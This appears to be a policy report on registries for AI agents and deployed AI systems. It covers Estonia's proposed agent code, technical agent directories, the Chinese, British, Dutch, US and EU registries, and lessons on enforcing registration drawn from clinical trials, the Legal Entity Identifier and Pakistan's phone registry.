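The comparison with companies is weaker when an agent's powers change. A business rarely changes its legal form, but a user can raise an agent's spending limit from €50 to €5,000 in a few seconds. Either the user would have to file again, which many would forget to do, or the payment service would have to refuse the higher limit until the registry entry was updated. A user could also split a large purchase among several agents in the lowest tier, so the limits would need to apply to all of a principal's agents combined.

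A more basic objection to any registry of agents is that a record does not control what an agent does. Company directors can read the rules they work under, and a court can punish them for breaking those rules. But an agent whose entry says it may only read documents can still send e-mail if its software lets it. The entry could later serve as evidence that the agent exceeded its authority, which might affect who pays for the damage.

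Blycha and colleagues try to meet this objection with a registry that is used each time an agent acts. In their design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, an organisation registers an AI system as a "legal object" attached to one or more identified legal persons. The organisation also attaches rules that a computer can evaluate, and software checks them when the agent acts. The design includes a way to revoke the agent's authority.

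This would make an entry much more than a contact address. It would also make registration harder, because somebody has to turn contracts and statutes into rules that a computer can apply. Blycha and colleagues list this drafting among the design's limits. Participants outside the framework are another limit, because the checking software does not constrain agents whose actions never pass through it. The design also still needs empirical validation.

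### Estonia's agent code

Estonia has gone furthest towards putting a state registry of agents into law. Its residents already have personal identification codes, which they use with electronic identity cards, so giving agents codes too seemed a natural extension. Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed an advisory board's proposal to do so on 17 June 2026. The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) describes a system in which AI could act for people, companies or organisations within limits that others could verify and audit.

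The June plan dealt with permissions as much as identity. A user could limit an assistant to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment or acting within a fixed financial limit. Gizmodo pointed out that the Prime Minister, in a post about the plan, did not explain when the system would start, how the government would enforce it or which agents it would cover.

By October there was a bill, and the government allowed 12 days for consultation on it. *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), an article in the Russian-language Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости, reported criticism from practitioners, state bodies and lawyers, while other ministries kept silent.

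Estonia's plan at first allowed both individuals and companies to register agents, and each person could have had several. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that only individuals will now be able to register, with one agent each, and that the government will see how that works before deciding on anything further. A shared register will link each code to a person, so that the authorities can check on whose behalf an agent is acting.

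Because each person has one code, this is in effect a registry of principals. It cannot have many more entries than Estonia has people, about 1.4 million, however many agents they use, so it is cheap to run. But a person who uses one agent for banking and another for shopping would have to register only one of them or use the same code for both. If they used the same code, it would not show which agent had acted.

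Leaving out companies is a bigger loss, because a company's agent may deal with thousands of customers, while a private person's agent mostly runs errands for that person. If employees used their personal codes for agents that work for their employer, the register would also list the wrong principal.

The sharpest criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government. In 11 pages of comments, it called the draft incomplete and contradictory and warned that adopting it in that form could be dangerous. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, said that registration alone would not make an agent secure. He said the agent would also need strong authentication and a means of signing, at a level comparable to the ID card or its phone-based equivalents, Mobile-ID and Smart-ID.

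Estonia's existing system shows why an agent needs its own secret key as well as a code. A personal code only identifies a person. The security comes from secret keys, which the holder unlocks with a PIN to log in or sign. If an agent had a code but no key, any other program could copy the code and pose as the agent. If the user instead lent the agent their own PIN, the agent could do everything the user can, and the website would record its actions as the user's.

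Ansper also warned that an agent with weaker security and broad authority could lower overall security. A thief would not need to defeat the ID card if an easily fooled agent could make the same payments. The government's case is helped by the fact that people already take similar risks. The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, noted that users give agents their credit card details to buy flights, and cited such cases as a reason for state regulation. The code could be safer than sharing card details, but only if it came with the keys and limits that Ansper wants.

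Vahtras replied that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, and would not give agents identities of their own. This aim is more modest than June's "digital identities for AI agents", and it should reassure anyone who feared that Estonia would soon treat software as a legal person. The reply doesn't answer Ansper, because a bank that receives a code still needs to know that the agent presenting it has a right to use it.

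Even the modest aim depends on agents declaring themselves. Suppose that agents make 200 of a website's 1,000 visits and show a code on half of those visits. The website can be fairly sure about those 100 visits. Of the other 900, 100 (about 11%) also come from agents, but the website can't tell which, and it could hardly turn away all 900. The bank in the earlier example knew that it was dealing with an agent, so it could treat a missing entry as a warning. The website can't treat a missing code that way, because ordinary human visitors don't have codes either.

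Estonia's cabinet approved a bill to create a code for AI agents on 12 November 2026, although only the State Chancellery, and no ministry, had approved the draft by the deadline. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reported that the bill would amend the Public Information Act. Its stated purpose is to separate a person's own actions from those of an agent, and to ensure that the agent's actions are safe, controllable and tied to a particular person (Деловые ведомости, *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику*, 2026). Supporters called the bill a bold step, and critics called it a PR stunt. The Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, must still pass it before it can become law.

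A register by itself can do little for the safety and control in that list, but other Estonian work may do more. ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent's leash in the receiving system* describes an Estonian working group's argument that an agent's limits belong in the systems that receive its actions. Under this approach, a bank's computer would refuse a payment above €200, whatever the agent had decided. This is a good answer to the objection that a record does not constrain what an agent does, because the limit holds even if the agent malfunctions or someone else takes control of it.

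The bank would still need to look up the limit and confirm that the principal had set it. Estonia's data protection regulator has questioned what an entry in the proposed register could prove, and ComplexDiscovery notes that Cybernetica also has doubts. An entry showing only that Mari has an agent is not evidence that she authorised this payment.

The state's information system agency (RIA) has accordingly divided the work between two projects. RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* explains that the AI identity initiative deals with how a person or business grants authority to an agent, while Reason Reserve deals mainly with how a public institution verifies that authority and keeps actions traceable. A code won't be much use to a public service until the two projects work together. The bill may therefore be early, because people could obtain codes before many services can act on them.

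### Technical directories

Software developers have meanwhile built their own directories to help agents find and connect to other computers and agents. For example, a directory gives an agent booking a hotel room the address of the hotel's computer, or of another agent that can reach it, and instructions for communicating with it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect agents to tools and data. Its official registry lists MCP servers, the programs that offer those tools, so the number of entries is a count of tools rather than agents. Each entry describes a server and points to where its code is kept.

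A publisher must prove that it has a right to the name it uses. If the name contains an account on GitHub, a code-sharing website, the publisher logs in to that account. If it contains a web domain, the publisher places a code in the domain's records or on its website. Software can do this check in seconds, which suits a list that anyone may join. The check stops a stranger from publishing under a bank's domain, but not from buying a similar domain and publishing under that. It also doesn't show that the tool is safe.

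Under the Agent2Agent Protocol, which lets agents communicate with one another, an agent's operator publishes an "agent card", a file describing what the agent does, where to reach it and how to log in. A directory can collect these cards automatically. A small clerical error can then reduce coverage, because a program that requires a certain field may reject a card without it, even though the agent works.

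The Agent Name Service, a proposal from 2025, borrows from the system that turns web names into network addresses. A provider applies to a registration authority, which checks the request, and the agent receives a digital certificate that others can verify. The agent's name includes its provider, what it can do and its version, so a provider that released a new version every week would need 52 names a year for one product.

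The NANDA index, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, stores as little as possible centrally. Its entry for an agent is a short record that points to a longer, signed file of facts held elsewhere. The operator can change those facts without changing the index, which should help keep them current. However, the index may continue to point to a file that nobody maintains.

Large organisations also identify agents internally. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has a working group on identities for "workloads", or running pieces of software. In such a system, an organisation gives each program a short-lived credential, which the program shows whenever it contacts another program. Drafts submitted to the working group would extend this approach to agents. Blycha and colleagues list this work alongside commercial products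 such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID.

They also point out that these technical systems can all establish that an agent exists and that somebody gave it technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether the person who granted the permission had the authority to do so. For example, a junior employee with the right password can give an agent access to the company's bank account without being authorized to, and the agent's certificates will still be valid.

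The table compares the main forms.

| Form | Who may list | Who checks what | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's agent code | Individuals, for one agent each | The state ties the code to a person | Companies' agents, and a person's other agents |
| IDs proposed by Chan and colleagues | Deployers, for each instance | The receiving service checks the issuer's signature | Most agents that people run themselves |
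| MCP registry | Anyone who controls a GitHub account or a domain | The registry checks the right to the name | Private servers, and the agents that use the tools |
| Agent Name Service | Providers that apply | A registration authority checks the provider | Individual instances |
| NANDA index | Operators of agents | The reader checks signatures on the facts | Agents whose operators publish nothing |
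| A company's identity system | The company's own staff | The company checks its own agents | Agents that staff use without approval |

In a central registry such as Estonia's, one body sets the rules and can be held to account for the result. That body can also report how many entries the registry has, and a court or bank knows where to look. But the registry covers only the people subject to its law, and every change has to go through the same office. Federated directories grow faster because each operator describes its own agents, wherever the operator is. However, nobody has a duty to make the list complete, and operators who do not want others to contact their agents have no reason to list them.

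Companies' internal identity systems may be the most promising source of data for achieving coverage. A public directory includes only the agents that someone chooses to list, whereas an employer that requires credentials on its network has a record of each agent it issues them to. The operator of a deployment registry could ask each company to summarize these records instead of filling out a new form for every agent. The summary would still omit agents that staff use without approval.

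## How complete existing registries of deployed AI systems are

Governments have barely begun to register agents, but several have listed other deployed AI systems for years. China lists services that companies offer to the public. The British, Dutch and US registries list systems that public bodies use, and an EU database will list high-risk systems from both the public and private sectors.

### China's filings

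The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs two parallel filing systems. The first, for algorithms, began with recommendation algorithms in March 2022 and added "deep synthesis" (AI-generated text, images, sound and video) in January 2023. The second, for generative AI services, began later in 2023. Providers must file if their service has "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization", but the rules define neither phrase. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), which compares the Chinese and British registries, found that in practice the duty covers every AI service open to the Chinese public, including those developed abroad.

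A company that has trained or fine-tuned a generative model must submit materials including a security self-assessment, its list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It then goes through rounds of consultation and testing with the local CAC office. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, puts the usual wait at two to five months. A company whose app just calls a model that someone else has filed only has to register the app with the local office.

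The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published its first batch of thirty algorithm filings in August 2022 (Carnegie Endowment, 2022). Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries as of November 2025, from 3,787 organisations, about three quarters of which had filed only once. Filings of generative services have also grown quickly, from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later (Cui, 2025) and 748 at the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives the latest official count, 1,245 services filed and 955 apps registered by 31 October 2026. Adding these to the algorithm filings would count many products twice, because a generative product needs both kinds of filing (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026).

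Coverage of public services should be high, because a provider that launches without a filing number breaks the law and some app stores refuse new apps that lack one. Apps already online must show the name and number of the model they use, so customers can see whether it has one. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, an analysis of filings up to April 2025, describes the two systems together as covering most public-facing generative tools. This is an informed judgement about what the systems include, and no independent count of unfiled services exists to test it.

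The nearest thing to such a count comes from an enforcement campaign that began in April 2026. In its first phase, the authorities acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Failure to file was one of several offences, along with weak content filters, poisoned data and missing labels on AI-generated material, and Xinhua gives no breakdown. If only one in ten of these products lacked a required filing, that would be 1,400 products, nearly two-thirds of the number of generative services and apps now on the lists (2,200). Some of the unfiled products have probably been taken offline since, which also raises coverage because they are no longer in scope.

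Even full coverage of public services would leave out much of Chinese AI. Qian notes that the registry omits systems companies use internally, non-public research such as military work, and overseas operations. It also tracks model families instead of versions. DeepSeek's V3, R1, V3.1 and V3.2 share one "DeepSeek" entry, so coverage of these models is 100% by family and 25% by version.

Providers are supposed to report any change to their filed information within ten working days. But the CAC's notice for September and October 2026 records a changed filing for only one generative service, out of more than a thousand. The notice may count only changes to the few details that the CAC publishes. Still, developers release new versions every few months, so the notice suggests that most entries describe the service as it was when the provider filed.

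The number of entries is also an imperfect measure of activity. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward for filing a model from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025, and Qian suspects that some companies filed to collect such payments. Their entries can still be accurate, but growth in the count may partly reflect higher payments from cities.

Relying parties get little use out of the algorithm registry. The CAC releases approved filings in batches as Word documents, and Pi and colleagues found no web page for searching them, so a bank that wanted to check a supplier would have to download every batch. The CAC does not publish the detailed safety documents, and outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly officials check them.

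### The UK before and after the mandate

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template on which public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use. A central website publishes the completed records. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. The government introduced it in November 2021 as a voluntary scheme, and fewer than ten tools were on the website in 2022. On 6 February 2024, the government made the standard mandatory for central departments, with some other public bodies to follow.

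The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025, eleven months after the order, and warned that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk, as LBC's *Out-of-date government IT systems ‘hampering public sector adoption of AI’* reported. Publication then sped up, reaching more than 70 records by May 2025, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, and 125 by April 2026.

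A deadline probably helped. The government listed the in-scope tools that departments had identified by March 2025 and promised to publish a record of each by the end of that year. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that the government did so.

Of the registries discussed here, this is the only one whose operator can point to complete coverage of a stated list. However, the departments wrote the list themselves, so any tool a department overlooked was missing from both the list and the website. The list also left out tools adopted after March 2025 and tools used by the departments' "arm's-length bodies", the associated public bodies that do much of the work that affects individuals. In May 2025 the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) set out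 a plan to extend the rollout to the remaining bodies.

Some of the 125 records are for tools outside the mandatory scope. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology registered a chatbot that answers its own staff's questions about human resources, and several local police forces have also filed records. These records can't count towards coverage of what the order requires. If 25 of the 125 records were voluntary and 200 tools were in scope, coverage would be 50%, but dividing 125 by 200 would give 63%.

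One of the police records shows how an entry can go out of date. In 2022 Hampshire and Thames Valley Police registered a tool to help officers grade the risk of further domestic abuse. The forces listed 46 risk factors in the record and promised an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025, Pi and colleagues found, the forces had neither added the assessment nor updated the entry, and only other sources revealed that the project was on hold. Each organisation decides which changes are big enough to report and has no deadline for reporting them. Nobody outside the organisation checks the record, and a department that files nothing faces no penalty. In 2022 a House of Lords committee had recommended regular reviews and some form of penalty.

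### Dutch promises and American inventories

The Dutch Algorithm Register, which opened in 2022, is formally voluntary, though ministers have come under growing pressure to fill it. It had 675 entries on 1 January 2025. After parliament passed several motions about the gaps, the ministries promised to register their high-risk AI systems, which official guidance calls category A, by the end of 2025. Parliament also asked each ministry for a plan to register its category B algorithms, which are "impactful" but need not involve AI.

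The Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) reports that the bodies under the ministry had 19 algorithms in the register in August 2025, and that the cabinet wants a complete and current overview. In a letter to parliament on the justice ministry's progress, its state secretary, Struycken, explained that the ministry's count left out the independent supervisors in its field. These supervisors register their own systems, so adding up the ministries' figures would miss them.

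*Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, an independent study by the Dutch national audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer), examined how often a selection of central government bodies used AI, whether or not they had registered it. Many of these bodies used AI, but each had a limited number of systems, used mostly for work that does not directly affect citizens, such as searching for and processing information.

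A fair estimate of the register's coverage would require searching it for each in-scope system that the auditors found. The search would have to include small organisations, because the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reports that these more often lag behind in managing AI for lack of staff. Their systems are probably the most likely to be missing. Dividing the number of register entries by the auditors' count of systems would not measure coverage, because the register also contains algorithms that are not AI and entries from municipalities, and the auditors counted internal tools that may belong to neither category.

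US federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, with limited exceptions. A 2020 executive order introduced this requirement, and Congress later put it into law. The White House budget office (OMB) combines the agencies' lists in its *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 for 2024.

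The total doubled in a year, but nobody can say how much of the increase came from new AI uses and how much from better reporting. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, found a similar rise at 11 agencies, from 571 reported AI uses in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. GAO relied on the agencies' own inventories, so both figures leave out any AI use that an agency failed to report.

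In an earlier audit that tested quality more directly, GAO compared the inventories of 23 civilian agencies with the official requirements. It told 15 of the agencies, about two thirds, to add missing information and bring their data into line with the guidance. It left out the Department of Defense, on which it had recently reported separately. The audit does not show what share of the agencies' AI was in the inventories.

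A yearly inventory also goes out of date quickly when use is growing this fast. Suppose the 2024 and 2025 inventories were both complete when finished, and agencies dropped no uses in between. By the time the 2025 inventory was finished, the 2024 one would have listed only 1,757 of 3,611 uses, or 49%. Agencies could therefore follow the rules exactly and still have inventories that missed about half of their uses just before the next update.

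### The EU database and exempt systems

The EU's database covers AI systems for uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and border control. Providers must register these systems before putting them on the market. Each entry gives the provider's name and contact details, the system's purpose, a short description of its data and how it works, the countries where it is available, and the provider's declaration that it meets the Act's requirements. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public, and providers register critical infrastructure systems nationally. Article 52 sets out a separate duty to notify the Commission of powerful general-purpose models.

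Article 6 exempts a system in a listed field from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. A program that converts CVs into a standard layout might qualify for this exemption, but one that profiles applicants cannot, because the Act always treats profiling in a listed field as high-risk.

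The provider itself decides whether its system is exempt, and it has an incentive to decide that it is, because an exempt system does not have to meet the Act's requirements on risk management, documentation and human oversight. No authority approves the decision before the system goes on sale. The Act therefore requires the provider to document its assessment and register the system even if it is exempt. The original Act also required the registry entry to name the ground for exemption and summarise the reasons.

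In November 2025 the Commission proposed deleting the registration duty for exempt systems in a package to cut paperwork. Providers would still have had to write an assessment and show it to authorities on request. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, kept the duty but simplified what providers have to enter. The same amendment, adopted in 2026, postponed the main high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so a meaningful coverage figure for the database is at least a year away.

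The Commission's proposal would have made it harder for regulators to find providers that break the law. Suppose that companies sell 100 AI tools for recruitment in the EU. Providers register 60 as high-risk, claim an exemption for 30, and ignore the law for the other 10. Of the 30 claims, 10 are wrong. If the database includes systems claimed as exempt, a regulator can find all 10 wrong claims by reading the 30. If it doesn't, 40 tools are missing from the database, and the regulator has no way to tell the 20 that are properly exempt from the 20 that are breaking the law.

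The regulator's power to ask for a written assessment doesn't solve this, because it has to know that a tool exists before it can ask. The regulator would also lose the chance to spot patterns, such as a dozen providers relying on the same doubtful reading of "narrow procedural task". Rejected applicants and researchers would lose even more, because they can't demand the document. Avoiding these losses seems worth requiring a short entry, which adds little work because the provider must do the assessment anyway.

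The simplified duty still misses the 10 providers who ignore the law, and any who don't realise that their product counts as AI or falls in a listed field.

### Comparing the registries

| Registry | When an entry is due | Latest count | Outside evidence of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Before launch | 1,245 generative services and 955 apps (October 2026) | Campaign against 14,000 products, for mixed offences |
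| UK | On government orders since 2024; voluntary before | 125 tools (April 2026) | None for unlisted tools |
| Netherlands | Voluntary, with ministers' promises | 675 algorithms (January 2025) | Audit of AI use at selected bodies |
| United States | Yearly, by law | 3,611 uses (2025) | Audit of the quality of 23 inventories |
| EU | Before sale, for high-risk and exempt systems | None yet: main duties start in December 2027 | None yet |

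The counts are very weak evidence of which approach works best. The voluntary Dutch register had over five times as many entries in January 2025 as the compulsory British one has had since, but the Dutch register accepts entries from every level of government, while the British requirement covers mainly central departments. The registers also count different things. A ministry that buys one chatbot and uses it to draft letters, summarise reports and answer staff questions could have three uses in the American inventory but one algorithm in the Dutch register. If the public never deals with the chatbot, it might fall outside the British scope and would fall outside China's rules.

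The British registry allows the best comparison, because the template and the country stayed the same while the duty changed. The number of records rose from fewer than ten before the order to 33 nearly a year after it, and to 125 a little over two years after it. The order seems to have had some effect, but much of the growth came only after departments had a list of tools to work through and a deadline. Departments were also adopting more AI during this period, and the government merged two teams working on the standard in early 2025, so it is impossible to tell from the figures how much each change contributed.

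China's launch rule gives providers a much stronger reason to file than British departments have, and the number of filings is consistent with that. But China never had a voluntary phase to compare against, and public demand for generative AI grew rapidly in the same years as the filings.

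## Getting people to file

Some Chinese app stores refuse new AI apps that have no filing number. This is a gate, a rule that people must file before they can get something they want, such as a sale, a payment or access to a network. A government without a gate can still fine people who don't file or reward those who do.

### The registrant's calculation

A registrant that knows about its duty and cares only about money will file if

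c < p × F + G

Here c is the cost of filing, p the chance that the authorities notice a missing entry, F the penalty, and G the value of what a gate would deny. The cost includes fees, time spent on the form, and any regulation that the entry might attract, minus any reward for filing. Most companies obey many laws that they would profit from breaking, so the formula mainly predicts what the least willing registrants will do.

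In New York, the fine F is small. The penalty is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That is about 0.07% of $500 million, the revenue above which a developer counts as large, and 0.0007% of revenue for a developer with $50 billion. According to the New York State Senate, the penalty also applies to false information left uncorrected. The chance of detection should be close to 100%, because anyone can compare the published list with the few companies known to train such models. But a developer that would rather not name its owners can afford to pay the fine.

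The state also charges large developers a proportionate share of the cost of running its oversight. Suppose that cost is $5 million a year, split equally among eight developers at $625,000 each. A developer that stays off the list and is certain to be caught gains nothing, because it still owes the $625,000, plus $365,000 in fines. But if the chance of being caught is only 60%, its expected bill is $594,000, slightly less than its share. The charge therefore gives a little-known developer more reason to hide than having to fill in the form does.

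New York has larger penalties too. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general can sue large developers for certain violations, including failing to submit required reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a court counted the disclosure statement among those reports, a developer's first year off the list could cost $1.365 million, which is still less than 0.3% of $500 million.

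The ban on operating without a current statement could cost a developer far more than the daily fines. A developer that earns 5% of its $500 million in New York would lose $25 million a year if it had to stop there, about 68 times a full year of daily fines. However, Section 1428 does not require customers to check the list before they buy, or cloud companies to check it before they rent out chips. The state's lawyers would have to go to court and win to stop a developer that hasn't filed from operating.

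McKernon and colleagues would set the fine, F, as a percentage of a developer's annual revenue. They cite EU privacy law, under which the maximum is 4%. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, that would be $20 million, so a 5% chance of detection would make the expected fine $1 million. But a start-up with a very large training run and no revenue would owe nothing. McKernon and colleagues allow a fixed daily fine as an alternative, and a law could charge whichever is higher.

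Rewards work best on registrants who were already almost willing to file. Xuhui District's payments probably led some developers to file, but a developer with something to hide will value secrecy more than the reward.

A gate withholds something a registrant needs until it files, which can put the registrant's whole business at stake. The gatekeeper also finds out that an entry is missing when the registrant makes a request, so the state needs fewer inspectors. How well gates work in practice depends on details that the designers of three older registries learned about from their own mistakes.

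### Medical journals and clinical trials

US law has required the registration of some clinical trials since 1997, mainly trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions, and the government opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Many trials fell outside the law. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members include the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *British Medical Journal*, announced its own registration requirement. Its members' journals would publish a trial that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005 only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* notes that trials that began recruiting earlier had until 13 September 2005 to register.

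The registry's staff measured the effect in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005). Between 20 May and 11 October, four weeks after the 13 September deadline, the number of entries rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714, with a spike in the weeks around the deadline. The number of organisations filing rose from 667 to 1,969.

The increase was greatest among those who most needed to publish. Universities, foundations and similar bodies had registered 273 trials of treatments by May and 4,825 by October. The total for companies rose from 2,064 to 4,734, while the total for US federal agencies, which had registered most of the trials already on the site, rose only 13%. Just over half of the newly registered trials from universities and similar bodies took place outside the United States. Journals can refuse papers from any country, so the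 editors' rule reached researchers whom US law did not cover.

Other pressures were growing at the same time. Merck had withdrawn the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a study linked it to heart problems, and MDedge reports that members of Congress introduced bills with penalties of up to $10,000 a day for not registering trials. Drug companies' trade associations had also promised in January 2005 to register more trials. Observational studies, in which researchers only observe patients, give a rough idea of how much these pressures mattered, because the editors' rule did not cover them. Entries for these studies still rose by 58%, compared with 76% for trials of treatments. Some researchers may have registered observational studies to be safe, but the comparison suggests that the rule did not cause the whole increase. The spike at the deadline is better evidence that the rule had a large effect.

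Zarin and colleagues could not say what share of trials had an entry, because nobody knew how many trials there were. Later researchers started from published articles instead. *Trial Registration Numbers Are Underreported in Biomedical Publications* examined reports of randomised trials published in core clinical journals in November 2010. In six journals whose editors belonged to the committee that made the rule, 38 of 39 articles included a registration number. In 49 other journals that had adopted the committee's requirements, only 95 of 190 did (50%), hardly better than the 45% in journals that had not adopted them. The six journals may attract better-organised trials, and some authors had registered but left out the number. Even so, the gap suggests that requiring registration for publication does little unless somebody checks.

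Journals also check for registration late, since researchers submit an article after the trial is over. *Registration of randomized controlled trials in nursing journals* cites a study of 698 trials published in five of the founding journals. Of these trials, 96% listed a registration number, but only 60% had been registered in advance. *Surgical trials and trial registers* found that 85 of 103 surgical trials were registered, but only 15 of them clearly before the trial began. A late entry is much less useful, because researchers who already know their results can choose which outcome to call the main one.

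Trials that never reach a journal avoid the journals' registration requirement. By some estimates these are up to half of all trials, and they include many with disappointing results, which were a main reason for having a registry. Japan added requirements at earlier stages. From April 2007 researchers had to register a trial to apply for certain health ministry grants, and from April 2009 the government's ethical guidelines called for registration of all trials in Japan. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* (Tang, Fukuzawa and colleagues, 2013) found a peak in filings around the journals' deadline in September 2005 and rapid growth from April 2009. Yet over the five years studied, only 10.9% of the academic trials in the registry had become public before they started.

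A gate improves only the fields that the gatekeeper checks. In May 2005, 120 of Merck's 132 drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov gave a vague term such as "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name. That month the journal editors announced that they would treat missing or uninformative fields as inadequate (ICMJE (2005)), and by October only one of Merck's 184 entries was still vague. The field for a trial's main outcome, which the registry treated as optional, improved less, and companies left it blank in 24% of the trials they added that summer.

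### The Legal Entity Identifier

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for a company, fund or other organisation that takes part in financial transactions. The G20 governments backed it after regulators struggled during the 2008 financial crisis to quickly identify the parties to cross-border deals. An organisation applies to an approved issuer, which checks its details against official records. The organisation should then confirm its details and pay a renewal fee each year.

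From 3 January 2018, EU trading rules required investment firms to get an LEI from each corporate client before providing any service that the firms would have to report to regulators. A company without an LEI risked losing access to European markets. According to the *Global LEI System Business Report* (2018) from GLEIF, the foundation that runs the system, the number of LEIs grew from 566,000 to 953,000 in the last three months of 2017, and issuers handed out more than 10,000 on the busiest days of December. New LEIs fell to 167,353 in the next quarter, according to GLEIF, and to about 600 a day by 2019, according to A-Team Insight.

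This is what the formula predicts. The Financial Stability Board's *Thematic Review on Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2019) found that a first LEI cost $65 or less in almost every country, which is trivial compared with losing the ability to trade. But the code had also become much cheaper since 2016, when the three largest issuers charged between $160 and $219. Revised EU rules on reporting derivatives also took effect in November 2017, so the trading rules were not the only reason for the surge.

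In December 2017 ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, learnt that some investment firms would not get codes from all their clients by the deadline, so it allowed a six-month grace period. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, explained that it then had to amend a validation rule in its reporting system. This suggests that the system would otherwise have rejected reports without a code, even for clients whose applications were pending. Finance Magnates reported that the regulators kept to the new date of 2 July 2018 after coverage had risen significantly.

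Nearly every derivatives trade in most major financial centres now involves a reporting firm with an LEI. Outside derivatives trading, coverage is very low. The Financial Stability Board estimated that only 2% to 7% of eligible organisations in Canada, the EU and the United States had a code, and concluded that this was too few for voluntary adoption to take over. Many smaller companies complained that they paid the fees while regulators and big banks got most of the benefit.

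Renewal is the weak point of the legal entity identifier (LEI) system. EU rules require about 350,000 parties to derivatives contracts to keep their LEI codes current, and under 1% of the codes in reports of those contracts had lapsed. Investment firms don't have to check that their clients have renewed. *The LEI in Numbers* (Kech, 2026) reports a mid-2026 renewal rate of 61.3% in the EU and 57.1% worldwide. An entry can still be correct after its code lapses, but nobody has confirmed it since then, and the organisation may have moved or merged.

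A rush of new registrants can hide this problem for a while. The number of lapsed LEIs grew by about 30,000 in 2017, but the share of all LEIs in good standing still rose to 84% that December because the new codes were not due for renewal until late 2018.

India had the highest renewal rate among major economies in early 2019, at 93%. Large borrowers there need an LEI to renew or extend their credit (GLEIF, 2024), so they face the requirement repeatedly. Japan's rate was almost as high, at 92%, although no rule there obliged companies to get an LEI. Perhaps organisations that chose to get one had a use for it and kept paying to renew it. A registry that isn't a condition for getting something else, such as credit, may therefore have few entries but keep them fairly current.

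### Pakistan's phones

Every mobile phone has a device number, the IMEI, which it sends to the network. In 2018 Pakistan began to use these numbers to stop unregistered phones from working. Arab News' *Time to disconnect as Pakistan looks to block mobile phones* reported that the telecoms regulator had texted more than 24 million subscribers asking them to register. The system went live on 1 December. According to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it automatically registers any compliant phone already in use on a local network.

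Automatic registration avoided a last-minute rush like the one for LEIs. Most owners of legitimate phones did not have to do anything, so c was zero for them, and the registry could have tens of millions of entries before blocking began. For a new phone, software compares part of the IMEI with an international database of models kept by the mobile industry's association (GSMA, 2023) and blocks the phone if its model is not listed. CW Pakistan reports that an unregistered phone works for 60 days and then stops unless its owner pays the import duties and taxes.

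The taxes make it expensive to register a phone from abroad, so sellers have a reason to copy a number that is already registered. CW Pakistan's *In 2022 PTA used DIRBS to stop 175000 stolen mobile devices* reports that the regulator found 880,000 cloned device numbers in use with 5.28 million phone numbers, an average of six each. In the year to mid-2025, the regulator blocked 72 million fake or replica devices and 27 million with duplicated or cloned numbers, but only 868,000 lost or stolen phones, according to ProPakistani's *PTA Blocks Nearly 100 Million Mobile Devices in One Year* (2026).

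A country of about 240 million people could not plausibly lose a hundred million working phones in a year, so the total of blocked devices may well include repeated blocks or numbers that were hardly used. Either way, large-scale copying had continued more than six years after the gate closed. A simple count of registered numbers would count the six phones that share one number as a single device.

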